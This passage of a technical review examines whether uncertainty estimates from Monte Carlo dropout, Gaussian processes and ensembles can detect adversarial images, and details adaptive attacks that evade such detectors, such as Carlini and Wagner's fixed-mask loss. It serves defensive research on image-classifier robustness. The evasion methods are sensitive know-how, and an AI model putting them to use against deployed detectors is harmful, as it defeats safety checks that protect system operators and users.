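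Smith and Gal took 3,000 random pairs of digits from different classes and compared two kinds of image halfway between them, double exposures and ambiguous digits generated by an autoencoder. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds. Mutual information was high for the double exposures but low for the ambiguous digits, because the dropout passes gave similar predictions, each split between the two classes. An entropy threshold would therefore reject genuine but badly written digits that a mutual information threshold would accept. This supports mutual information as a measure of unfamiliarity, provided that the autoencoder produces images near the manifold of real digits. High mutual information doesn't identify an attack, since a double exposure is unfamiliar too. In Smith and Gal's published test on photographs of cats and dogs, mutual information also did much better than predictive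 entropy.

Their map of the latent space exposed a more serious weakness. They trained an autoencoder with only two numbers in its code, so that every code was a point on a plane, then decoded points across the plane and ran a dropout network on the images. The scores were sensible near the training data. Farther out, the network confidently assigned digit labels to meaningless shapes in some regions, including one shape it labeled 2. In other regions predictive entropy was high but mutual information was low, which means that the dropout passes gave similarly uncertain predictions for images unlike anything in the training set.

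Gal and Smith later examined these holes with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Smith and Gal attribute them to the narrowness of the dropout distribution, and here too, pooling the passes of a few networks trained from different random starts removed some of them. The improvement was visible on the map, but Smith and Gal did not report it as a detection rate, and they warn that such an ensemble is not guaranteed to match the true posterior.

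Rawat and colleagues found a related failure with random images. They drew pixels jointly from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the MNIST training set, and their dropout network labelled many of the resulting images with high confidence. These images are far from any real digit, so an attacker limited to small perturbations couldn't produce them. However, the off-manifold argument requires uncertainty to rise with distance from the training data, and these images show that dropout uncertainty does not always do so.

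### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on newer systems repeats the basic finding but measures detection little more carefully. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) applied dropout to a classifier for images of landmines and unexploded ordnance. The classifier labelled one clean image correctly with an uncertainty of 0.222. Attacking the image with FGSM or PGD changed the label and raised the uncertainty, PGD more than FGSM. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that dropout uncertainty rose sharply under attack in a network that recognises attributes of celebrity faces. A rise is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many clean images a detector would have to reject to catch the attacked ones.

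*Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a working system. Its classifier distinguishes natural photographs from generated ones. The researchers combined the entropy of Monte Carlo dropout predictions, the variance of a Gaussian process on network features, and several measures of how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the network's weights. An optimisation procedure chose how much each score counted and set the rejection threshold. The combined score rejected about 61% of successful FGSM and PGD attacks, while the Gaussian process alone rejected up to 80%. Adding dropout and the other measures lowered the catch rate, but Yumlembam and colleagues value the combination because it rarely rejects correct predictions. They also describe dropout uncertainty as often too sensitive to the dropout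 settings.

There is evidence that even very small attacks can make large pre-trained models more confident. CLIP is trained to match images with text, and can classify a picture by comparing it with a written description of each class. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested it on 16 datasets with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The attacks ran for 100 steps with a perturbation limit of 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. On most of the datasets, both accuracy and predictive entropy fell. This was not a test of dropout, but if every dropout pass were as confident in the same label as the model was here, there would be very little disagreement to detect.

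It is hard to find tests of Monte Carlo dropout on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and have replaced convolutional networks in many systems. Detectors for these models have used other signals. In *Protego*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) observed that attacks change which parts of an image a transformer attends to. They trained a detector on these changes, and it achieved a ROC-AUC above 0.95 for each of six attacks. Because the detector learns from attacked images, it is unclear, as with the earlier regressions, how well it would detect unfamiliar attacks.

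*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty over batches of images rather than single images. It compares each incoming batch with a clean reference set by how widely the features spread and how they respond to small random noise. With batches of only ten attacked images and a perturbation limit of 4/255, the test detected almost every batch. Zhou and colleagues note that an attack may make the features either more or less spread out, so their test looks for a change in either direction. This avoids the mistake that a simple dropout threshold makes on the longer BIM attack. However, the test does not identify which images in a batch were attacked, and it can also react to a harmless change in the kind of pictures arriving.

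### What a fixed attack can measure

A single ROC-AUC for several attacks depends on the mixture the experimenter chose. Feinman and colleagues' five CIFAR-10 values average 0.865, close to the overall figure of 0.855, but an attacker can choose the attack that the detector catches least well. That was FGSM, with a ROC-AUC of 0.722, although it needs only one gradient and left the network correct on just 7% of the images. Replacing FGSM in the mixture with another attack like JSMA would have raised the overall figure without improving the detector.

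The settings of each attack matter as much as the choice of attack. An attacker who knows nothing about any detector may still run BIM past the decision boundary to get a confident error, and Tuna and colleagues say attackers mostly prefer this version for that reason. A test that stops BIM at the boundary would therefore overestimate how well dropout detects attacks, even when attackers ignore the detector. Varying the attack's strength, as Tuna and colleagues did, is more useful because it shows the range in which the score stops working.

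A detector's success in these tests is harder to interpret than its failure. Success means that an attacker would have to change the attack, perhaps only the number of steps, but it doesn't measure how much larger the change to the image would have to be. Measuring that requires an attack that includes the detector in its objective.

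## Gaussian processes and ensembles tested against attacks that ignore the detector

Monte Carlo dropout did worst when an attack continued past the decision boundary and the network became confident of the wrong label. Gaussian processes and ensembles should both do better in this case, because a Gaussian process returns to its prior uncertainty far from the training data and an ensemble's members vary more than dropout samples. Several groups have attacked these models without trying to evade a detector, but some measured only robustness or average entropy, neither of which shows how many attacked images a detector would catch.

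### FGSM on the hybrid network

Bradshaw and colleagues attacked an ordinary convolutional network and their hybrid, which replaces the network's final layer with a Gaussian process. On MNIST, the hybrid's error rose much more slowly than the network's as the FGSM step grew. They suspected that the difference was partly due to a weakness of the attack. The gradient at a clean digit points away from the region where the correct class is probable. That direction usually leads towards another class when the final layer is linear, but with an RBF kernel it may lead to a region where no class is probable and the correct one is still slightly more likely than the others.

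A second test supports this suspicion. The hybrid made more errors on images computed against the ordinary network than on images computed against the hybrid itself. An attacker who knew the hybrid's weights could also have used the first set of images, so the direct attack understated how vulnerable the hybrid was.

On the transferred images, the hybrid still had lower error and a higher log likelihood (the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) than the ordinary network with the same base. But a deeper ordinary network, with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, did about as well as the hybrid on both measures. The hybrid's main advantage was in predictive entropy, which rose far more quickly and approached its maximum when the steps were large, as it should far from the inducing points. However, Bradshaw and colleagues plotted average entropy and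 gave no ROC-AUC, and the rise was clearest for large changes, which are the easiest to detect.

The hybrid's lead was smaller on CIFAR-10. For these attacks they used a network that was shallower than their 40-layer one and misclassified about 22% of clean images. FGSM now worked against the hybrid, and small steps fooled both models, although the hybrid generally had lower error and higher entropy. They suggest that the features of CIFAR-10 classes don't form such distinct clusters, so a step away from one class is more likely to reach another.

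Some of the hybrid's extra entropy is also built in. The best version learned a value of about 0.04 for $\beta$, the probability reserved for the classes it doesn't predict, so its predictive entropy is at least 0.26 for every image. This minimum doesn't help detection because it is the same for clean and attacked images.

The Gaussian process helped more with unfamiliar images that nobody had attacked. Bradshaw and colleagues tested their MNIST models on Semeion, a set of handwritten digits that often run right up to the edge of the picture. The deeper ordinary network was the most accurate, at 45% compared with the hybrid's 32%, but the hybrid had a better log likelihood, at −2.84 compared with −4.84. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes would score −2.30. The hybrid had no such clear advantage over the deeper network on transferred FGSM images, possibly because attacked digits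 keep more of the features of ordinary digits than the Semeion ones do.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack on the hybrid

Bradshaw and colleagues also ran the $L_2$ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 MNIST images. It failed to find an adversarial version of 381 images for the hybrid, but never failed against the ordinary networks. Where it succeeded against the hybrid, the change was on average 0.529 larger than for the ordinary network with the same base, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1. On CIFAR-10, it failed against the hybrid on 207 of 1,000 images, and the successful changes were on average 0.071 larger, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the pixels, the extra distance is about 2.4 levels out of 255 on MNIST and a third of a level on CIFAR-10.

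They warn that they used the attack's default settings and that tuning might make it more effective. Some of the 381 images may well also have had adversarial versions nearby that the attack missed because its optimiser had no usable gradient. The attack normally uses logits, but the hybrid has none, so they calculated the difference in logits that a softmax layer would have needed to produce the same probabilities, $\log(p_a/p_b)$ for classes $a$ and $b$. With $\beta = 0.001$, as in most of their experiments, probabilities stay between about 0.00011 and 0.999, so the difference can't exceed 9.1, and it barely changes with the image when the hybrid is nearly certain. Carlini and Wagner had found the same kind of flat region in losses built on softmax probabilities.

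We can learn little about detection from the successful attacks either, because they stopped close to the decision boundary. On the images that fooled each model, the average log likelihood of the correct label was −0.828 for the hybrid and −0.718 for the ordinary network. These correspond to probabilities of 0.44 and 0.49, so neither model was confident in its prediction. A threshold on predictive entropy would probably have caught many of these images with or without a Gaussian process.

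### Gaussian-process classifiers without a network

Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, removed the network and applied an RBF kernel directly to the inputs. They used four two-class problems: MNIST 3s against 8s, MNIST 1s against 9s, spam email, and malware in PDF files. In a two-class Gaussian process, the sign of a single function determines the label, and its size determines the confidence. Their detector rejected an input if the mean or variance of this function fell outside a 95% interval estimated from clean test data.

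Some attacks followed the gradient of the Gaussian process's mean and ignored its variance, while others were transferred from different models. The table gives the percentage of inputs rejected when the attacks came from an ordinary neural network.

| Data | Clean | FGSM, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.2 | FGSM, 0.4 | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8.1 | 5.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 |
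| MNIST, 1 or 9 | 8.9 | 3.7 | 8.8 | 100 | 31.3 | 0.2 |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Malware | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |

The percentages cover every input that the attack produced, including those that didn't fool the classifier, so some of the low figures are less serious than they look. On malware, the Gaussian process still labelled at least 95% of the inputs from these attacks correctly, which left few errors to detect. On the 1s and 9s, it labelled 93.2% correctly at a step of 0.2. At a step of 0.3, its accuracy fell to 54.3%, and the detector rejected 83.2% of the inputs.

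FGSM was more effective when computed on the Gaussian process itself. At a step of 0.2 on the 1s and 9s, the classifier labelled only 51% correctly and the detector rejected 32%, so at least 17% of the digits were accepted with the wrong label.

The failure on 3s and 8s probably comes from a badly fitted kernel. Grosse and colleagues report that the function's average size on clean digits is about $10^{-8}$. They call this quantity a variance in a caption but a mean in the text. It must be the mean, because it shrinks towards zero as the attack grows, whereas the variance of a Gaussian process rises to its prior value. In the earlier one-point example, the mean drops to $10^{-8}$ about six length-scales from the data. The classifier was therefore already close to its prior on ordinary 3s and 8s, so its uncertainty could hardly rise.

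On malware, large FGSM steps brought the mean practically to zero, so the classifier was almost totally uncertain, yet the detector accepted every input. The 95% interval evidently included zero. A rule that flagged means close to zero, which here amounts to flagging high predictive entropy, would have caught these inputs.

The same applies to the Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ attack, which the detector almost never caught on any dataset. Grosse and colleagues observe that the RBF kernel also measures distance in $L_2$, so an attack that keeps this distance small may leave the variance almost unchanged. In the one-point example, moving a tenth of a length-scale from the training point raises the variance only from 0.01 to 0.02, out of a maximum of 1. But on the 1s and 9s, the average size of the mean fell from 3.49 for clean digits to between 0.18 and 0.43, which corresponds to a probability of at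 most about 0.6 for the predicted class. An entropy threshold might have caught these digits, although an attacker could avoid this by moving the images further past the decision boundary.

### An ensemble trained to disagree

Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, used disagreement between networks as the detection score. They had five members, like the standard deep ensemble, but trained them together and rewarded them for disagreeing. If $p_n(x)$ is the list of probabilities from member $n$, $p_{ny}(x)$ its probability for the correct label $y$, and $\tilde x$ the image with random noise added, the loss is

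$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \log p_{ny}(x) + \lambda \binom{N}{2}^{-1} \sum_{n<m} p_n(\tilde x)^\top p_m(\tilde x).$$

The first term rewards correct labels on clean images, and the second penalises agreement on noisy ones. Two members that both predict (0.9, 0.1) have an agreement of 0.82, which falls to 0.18 if one of them predicts (0.1, 0.9) instead. The penalty applies even when the members agree on the correct label. Bagnall and colleagues hoped this would make the members' decision boundaries differ, so that if an attack fooled one member, others would disagree with it.

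At test time, each of the five members ranks the labels, starting from 0 for its top label, and the detector adds up the ranks for each label. If three members rank the label 7 first and two rank it second, its total is 2. The detector rejects an image if the lowest total exceeds a threshold, which was 2 on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 threshold is lenient, because an image would pass even if its lowest total came from a label that all five members ranked second.

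| Images | Rejected on MNIST (%) | Rejected on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Random noise | 30.4 | 39.2 |
| FGSM | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| BIM | 99.7 | 48.8 |
| DeepFool | 45.0 | 42.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ensemble's weights known | 97.7 | 68.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner, "oblivious" attacker | 3.4 | 6.4 |

Except in the oblivious attack, the attackers knew the ensemble's weights but tried only to change its predicted label. FGSM was the easiest attack to detect, but it had been the hardest on CIFAR-10 for Feinman and colleagues' combination of dropout and density. BIM was a better test than FGSM, because Bagnall and colleagues had chosen the amount of training noise partly by how well the ensemble detected FGSM. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.03, about half of the BIM images passed the detector, and the ensemble labelled only 2% of those correctly.

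The strangest result is that the oblivious attacker, who knew less about the ensemble, was much harder to detect. This did little harm on MNIST, where the ensemble still labelled 81.6% of the images correctly. On CIFAR-10 it labelled only 48.4% correctly and rejected 6.4%. In another oblivious test with $\kappa$ raised to 250, accuracy fell to 9.6% and the detection rate was only 7.0%. The average $L_2$ change was 3.3, which Bagnall and colleagues consider very high.

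They had expected the attack on the ensemble itself to produce agreement, because it raises the sum of the members' logits for the wrong label. The opposite happened, possibly because one or two members can dominate the sum. If one member has an enormous logit for "dog", the ensemble's total is highest for "dog" even when the other four disagree with each other. An image that fools an ordinary network may instead exploit features that all five members have learned, so they agree on the wrong label.

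Random noise caused many false alarms. The noise was weak enough for the ensemble to label 97.3% of noisy MNIST digits correctly, yet the detector rejected 30.4% of them. Training the members to react to noise had made the detector too sensitive to it. This training also makes the experiment a poor guide to ordinary deep ensembles, whose members are trained separately and are not rewarded for disagreeing.

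### Disagreement in the last few layers

*LiBRe* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2021) builds an ensemble by copying only the last few layers of a trained network, such as the final block of a ResNet-50, and sharing the rest. The copies start from the same trained weights. During fine-tuning, each training image goes to a randomly chosen copy so that their weights diverge. Deng and colleagues prefer this to Monte Carlo dropout, which they criticise for sampling networks that all represent roughly the same function.

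Their score measures how much the features vary between copies. If copy $t$ gives an image the features $z^{(t)}$ and $\bar z$ is the average over $T$ copies, the score is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|z^{(t)} - \bar z\|^2.$$

They chose features so that the method would also work for face recognition and object detection, where a system may not output a list of class probabilities. Using features is also an advantage for catching attacks because $U$, unlike softmax variance and mutual information, can be large even when the average prediction is confident. Two copies could both give "dog" a probability of 0.99 and still have very different features.

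Deng and colleagues supplement this variety by adding uniform random noise to training images and training the model to give high uncertainty on the noisy images. They argue that Bayesian uncertainty alone can be unreliable on adversarial images, which look much like clean ones and which an attacker has chosen for their effect on the network. They acknowledge that this training moves the model away from a true Bayesian posterior but report that it significantly improves detection.

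They argue that random noise covers every kind of adversarial change within the limit. Any allowed change could occur by chance, but random noise almost never resembles an attack. In a linear model with equal-sized weights and as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image, FGSM changes the output about 96 times as much as uniform noise with the same limit typically does. The method therefore depends on uncertainty learned from noise carrying over to changes with a far larger effect. Bagnall and colleagues relied on a similar assumption, and on CIFAR-10 it held for FGSM but only about half the time for BIM.

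### An evidential network compared with dropout

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) describes a network that computes its uncertainty in a single pass. The network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes. With $S = \sum_k (e_k + 1)$, the probability of class $k$ is $(e_k + 1)/S$ and the uncertainty is $K/S$. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1 and all classes are equally likely. With ten classes, 40 units of evidence for one of them and none for the others, $S$ is 50, the uncertainty is 0.2 and that class has a probability of 0.82. A penalty during training pushes evidence for wrong classes towards zero.

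Sensoy and colleagues compared the evidential network with Monte Carlo dropout, an ordinary softmax network and several other Bayesian networks. They attacked each model with FGSM, using that model's own weights, on MNIST and on a five-class version of CIFAR-10. On attacked MNIST digits, dropout was the most accurate method, but it stayed highly confident even in its mistakes. The evidential network was less accurate but much more uncertain about its mistakes. On the five CIFAR-10 classes, it was again more uncertain about its mistakes than the other methods were.

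The evidential network therefore did best on uncertainty, but Sensoy and colleagues plotted only accuracy and average entropy, so its lead can't be expressed as a detection rate. Average entropy also favours a network that is uncertain about every image. In the example with 40 units of evidence, the entropy is already 38% of its maximum.

The dropout result conflicts with the MNIST experiments by Li and Gal and by Rawat and colleagues, in which dropout's entropy rose with the FGSM step size. The difference may come partly from the networks, which differed across all three studies, and partly from averaging over all attacked digits. A model that still labels many of the digits correctly is rightly confident about those, which lowers the average uncertainty, but this can't account for confident mistakes.

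Sensoy and colleagues left deep ensembles out of the attack test because they had trained the ensembles on adversarial images, as originally proposed, and considered the comparison unfair. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an ensemble would have beaten dropout. Schweighofer and colleagues' QUAM paper (2023) also compares uncertainty methods, but its ImageNet-A test uses unaltered photographs that models often misclassify, so success on it is not evidence that a method can detect attacks.

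### Batches instead of single images

USAD, the batch test from Zhou and colleagues, uses the word *uncertainty* in a different sense. It doesn't sample several models or compute a Gaussian process's predictive variance, but relies on the features of one ordinary classifier. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a batch's features is

$$V = 1 - \text{the average similarity between two different images in the batch}.$$

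If the average similarity is 0.8 in a clean reference set and 0.6 in an incoming batch, the spreads are 0.2 and 0.4. The test squares the difference between the spreads, giving 0.04, and combines the result with the comparison of how the features respond to noise. The method sets the threshold by shuffling images between the sets to find how large a difference chance alone produces. This limits false alarms to about 5% of clean batches.

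Zhou and colleagues compared USAD mainly with other tests for batches, which transform the features with a kernel and then look for a shift in their average position. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD, USAD detected 100% of batches of ten, while the best competitor detected 75.2% of batches of ten and 97.8% of batches of 20, so USAD's main advantage was that it needed fewer images.

Almost all of that advantage came from the spread of the features. Spread alone also detected every batch of ten, while the response to noise alone detected 48.6%. Combining the two worked worse than spread alone when attacks were rare. In batches of 50 images with only ten adversarial, spread alone flagged 77.8% of batches, USAD 35.0%, and the best competitor 9.6%.

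## Attacks that target the prediction and the uncertainty together

An attacker who knows that a system rejects uncertain images has to meet two conditions. The classifier must give the image a wrong label, and the uncertainty score $U$ must stay at or below the rejection threshold $\tau$. In the style of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the problem is to minimise

$$\|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x' \text{ having a wrong label and } U(x') \le \tau.$$

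A non-adaptive attack doesn't have to satisfy the condition on $U$, so the smallest adaptive change is at least as large as the smallest non-adaptive one. The difference in size measures how much robustness the detector adds. To estimate it, the attacker has to optimise through several sampled networks at once, and a mistake in that optimisation makes the detector look stronger than it is.

### Which average to attack

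Suppose $T$ sampled networks give the correct label the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, with average $\bar p$. The system predicts from the average, so an attacker who wants any wrong label should raise $-\log \bar p$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla(-\log \bar p) = -\frac{\sum_i \nabla p_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \sum_i w_i \nabla(-\log p_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

The attack weights each network's gradient in proportion to the probability that network still gives the correct label. A simpler attack averages the networks' losses, which weights every gradient equally, by $1/T$. It is usually weaker because it can raise the average loss by making an already fooled network even more wrong. The table shows two possible changes to an image that three networks sort into two classes.

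| Change to the image | Probabilities of the correct label | Average probability | Average of the losses | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.650 | 1.03 | 0.43 |
| Pushes the fooled network further | 0.95, 0.95, 0.0005 | 0.634 | 2.57 | 0.46 |
| Weakens the other two | 0.70, 0.70, 0.05 | 0.483 | 1.24 | 0.73 |

Only the second change alters the predicted label, but an attacker who averages the losses would strongly prefer the first. The average of the losses is never smaller than the loss of the average prediction, so raising the former may not raise the latter.

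Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, derive the same ratio for Bayesian models in general. When the distribution over weights is continuous, the attacker can only estimate the numerator and denominator from samples, and the ratio of these estimates is biased. Arce et al. remove the bias by adding randomly chosen correction terms. An attacker facing a deep ensemble doesn't need this correction, because they can compute the exact gradient of an average over a few known networks.

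### Gradients that mislead the attacker

An attack with the right objective is still unlikely to succeed if the gradient doesn't help it find adversarial images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes defences that stop gradient attacks even though adversarial images still exist. It distinguishes three causes of unhelpful gradients. Some defences contain steps that have no usable derivative or are numerically unstable. Others are random, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. A third group chains so many computations together that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

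The main difficulty in attacking dropout is its randomness. An attacker can deal with this by averaging the gradient over many random draws at every step, because the gradient of the expected output equals the expected gradient. Suppose the gradient for one pixel has a mean of 0.1 across dropout masks and a standard deviation of 1. If the distribution is roughly normal, a single draw has the right sign about 54% of the time, while the average of 100 draws has the right sign about 84% of the time.

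Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference, all presented as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. One of the six, by Dhillon and colleagues, randomly switches off units at test time, much like Monte Carlo dropout, but it does so to protect the label and has no detector. The attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.031, about 8 out of 255.

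Several symptoms suggest that an attack has failed for this reason:

- one step works better than many;
- images transferred from another model work better than a white-box attack;
- an attack with no size limit doesn't always succeed;
- random search finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed;
- raising the size limit doesn't raise the success rate.

Bradshaw and colleagues' hybrid showed two of these symptoms on MNIST, one with transferred images and one with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which doesn't limit how much an image can be changed. Their results are therefore weak evidence that a Gaussian-process head makes a network harder to attack.

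### Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout uncertainty

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked the dropout half of Feinman and colleagues' detector. They ran each image through the network 30 times and summed the variances of the class probabilities. They had found that using more than 20 passes made little difference. On MNIST, they rejected images with a sum above 0.02. With two classes, this threshold allows each class's probability to vary between passes with a standard deviation of up to 0.1.

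The detector did well against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. On MNIST, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images while rejecting fewer than 1% of clean ones. It caught 75% of Carlini–Wagner images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

For the first adaptive attack, they used a method that had already beaten other detectors. They treated "adversarial" as an extra class with the logit

$$(1 + U(x) - \tau)\cdot \max_i Z(x)_i.$$

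When $U$ exceeds $\tau$ and the largest logit is positive, the combined classifier picks the extra class, so any image it assigns to an ordinary class has also passed the detector. The detector still caught 60% of the images from the usual Carlini–Wagner attack on this classifier.

This was a failure of the attack. $U$ depends on softmax probabilities, which bring back the scaling problem that the original attack avoids by using logits. Carlini and Wagner therefore left $U$ out altogether. They drew $K$ dropout masks, held them fixed, and added up the attack's ordinary loss over the resulting networks:

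$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

If all $K$ networks classify the image as the target label $t$, a network with a new random mask will probably do the same, and the variance will be low. The attack's loss is a sum of separate losses, but it avoids the problem in the table above. Once the target leads by $\kappa$ in one network, that network's term stops falling, so pushing it further does not reduce the loss.

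The score can be high even when every network predicts the same label. With two classes and $\kappa = 0$, the target's probability can range from 0.5 to 1, and the total variance can reach 0.125. With $\kappa = 3$, every network that meets the goal gives the target a probability of at least 0.953, so the total variance can't exceed about 0.001, well below the threshold of 0.02.

The new attack fooled the dropout defence 98% of the time, but needed larger changes to the images. On MNIST the average $L_2$ distance rose from 2.05 for an undefended network to 3.68. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is an increase from 7% to 13% of the pixel range, and Carlini and Wagner thought the changes were close to becoming visible. On CIFAR-10 the distance rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but that is only about 5 levels out of 255 when spread evenly, and they describe the changes as entirely imperceptible.

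Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker who doesn't have the defender's network. They trained two networks on different parts of the MNIST data and attacked one of them. The images fooled the other network 90% of the time, or 98% when the average distance was increased by about 15%, to 4.23. An image that fools a network under many random dropout masks doesn't depend on the details of that network, so it tends to fool others too. On CIFAR-10, transferable images need about four times the usual distance, which probably explains most of the fivefold increase. Of the ten defences they tested, they call dropout the only one that their attacks did not completely break, and they consider randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

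The density score, the other half of Feinman's detector, did worse on photographs. Feinman and colleagues found that the Carlini–Wagner attack nearly always lowered the score on CIFAR-10. In Carlini and Wagner's test, with a different network, the score rose on 80% of the images, so a detector looking for low density would miss most of them even though the attack was not adapted to evade it. On MNIST the score caught the adversarial images, and the attackers had to add a penalty for low density, which raised the average distance to 3.81, slightly more than for dropout.

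There is strong evidence that dropout variance fails to detect this attack, at least on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded almost every time on networks of the kind the detector was designed for, and on CIFAR-10 nobody would notice the changes to the images. Switching to mutual information or predictive entropy probably wouldn't help much, since both are also low when nearly all the dropout samples confidently agree.

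### Confident, low-uncertainty inputs for Gaussian processes

In 2017 Grosse and colleagues had been fairly hopeful about Gaussian processes, but their attacks ignored the predictive variance. A year later the group made the variance part of the attack. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, looked for the smallest change $\delta$ that satisfies

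$$\text{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \text{uncertainty}(x),$$

where the confidence is in the wrong class. The uncertainty condition is strict. An attacked input that meets it is no more uncertain than the original, so any threshold that accepts the original also accepts the attacked version.

The attack was intended for Bayesian neural networks, but their uncertainty changes too abruptly for an optimiser to follow easily, so a Gaussian-process classifier served as a smoother substitute. The classifier was trained on only 750 examples for each of five two-class problems: spam, two pairs of MNIST digits, trousers against ankle boots, and sandals against sneakers.

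The attack succeeded on every input, although the confidence often stopped at about 0.948. Adding the uncertainty condition required little or no extra change to the inputs. For the digits 1 and 9, the average change per pixel was 0.053 with or without it. For 3 and 8 it rose from 0.029 to 0.030, and for spam from 0.006 to 0.008 per feature. This is probably because, with an RBF kernel, an input must already be fairly close to training examples of the wrong class to reach a confidence of 0.95, and the variance is low there too.

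Grosse and colleagues then tested the same inputs on three other models: a Gaussian process trained on different data, an ordinary neural network and a Bayesian neural network. Accuracy fell on nearly all the tasks. For comparison, they also tested Carlini–Wagner inputs transferred from an ordinary network. The Bayesian network was generally uncertain when it misclassified these, so a threshold would have helped catch the errors. It was often confident, with low uncertainty, when it misclassified the inputs built against the Gaussian process, and it classified some of them correctly with low confidence. A threshold could therefore reject correct answers and accept wrong ones.

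The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Carlini–Wagner attack, because they set $\kappa$ to 0.7. With two classes, that corresponds to a confidence of about 0.67 on the attacked network, compared with 0.95 for their own attack. The higher confidence might explain part of the difference. They show the transfer results as histograms and don't give the share of attacks that a detector would catch. Their conclusion that such uncertainty measures "cannot be used as a defense" is reasonable for the small classifier they attacked directly, but it goes further than the transfer results support.

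Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018) make a related theoretical argument in *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*. A classifier could accept an input only if it lies within a fixed radius of a training example, with the radius small enough that no input inside it belongs to another class. An attack can't fool this classifier, because every accepted input gets the right label. A Gaussian process behaves the same way if its kernel treats all the training examples as unrelated and the system rejects weak predictions. But then the examples never combine to inform a prediction, and the model learns nothing beyond their immediate surroundings. As soon as they do combine, it accepts inputs outside the safe radii. The argument covers only guarantees with one fixed radius, but it explains why shortening the length-scale until attacks fail would also make a detector reject ordinary images.

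The evidence of failure is strong for Gaussian-process classifiers on small problems. It is indirect for deep networks with a Gaussian-process head, including SNGP and DUE, because these experiments didn't attack one. An attacker who can control a network's features could try the same strategy in feature space, but it would take experiments to find out how much the image would have to change.

### Ensembles and combinations of defences

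An attacker could also adapt Carlini and Wagner's reformulated loss to a deep ensemble by replacing the $K$ dropout masks with the ensemble's members and searching for an image that all of them give the same wrong label. The ensemble has no randomness at test time, so the attacker can check in advance whether the image works. But the members differ from one another more than dropout masks do, so the attacker may have to change the image more.

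Much of the work on breaking ensembles concerns other designs. In 2017 Warren He and colleagues tested whether several weak defences could form a strong one. They examined an ensemble of specialist networks, a method that compares predictions on simplified copies of an image, and a combination of three detectors that included Feinman and colleagues'. An adaptive attacker beat all three defences with small changes to the images. Adding a detector gives the attacker another condition to satisfy, but this helps the defender only if few nearby images meet all the conditions.

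Tramèr and three co-authors attacked 13 published defences in 2020 and circumvented all of them. The 13 included an ensemble trained to encourage different predictions among its members and another that mixed networks of different numerical precision. Most of the original papers had already tested their defences with attacks meant to be adaptive, so passing such a test is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack suits the defence.

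The same pattern recurred in 2024, when Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It combines predictions from several layers of one network, which receives the image at several resolutions with random noise added. They reported accuracies under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Later that year Jie Zhang and colleagues found that the randomness and the way of combining predictions had obscured the gradients. Their adaptive attacks reduced accuracy to below 15% on both datasets.

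None of these is a standard deep ensemble that rejects images on which its members disagree. They are good evidence that combining models doesn't prevent adaptive attacks, but weaker evidence about how much harder checking for disagreement makes an attack. Bagnall and colleagues' ensemble is closer because it used disagreement as its detection score, though its members were trained in an unusual way. It missed most of the high-confidence images transferred from another network.

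### Changing only the uncertainty

An attacker can also leave the predicted label unchanged and alter only the uncertainty. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that makes networks more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones without reducing accuracy. The attack worked against softmax confidence, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout on ImageNet, with architectures such as MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. Very small changes to the images severely degraded the uncertainty estimates, and larger ones made them useless.

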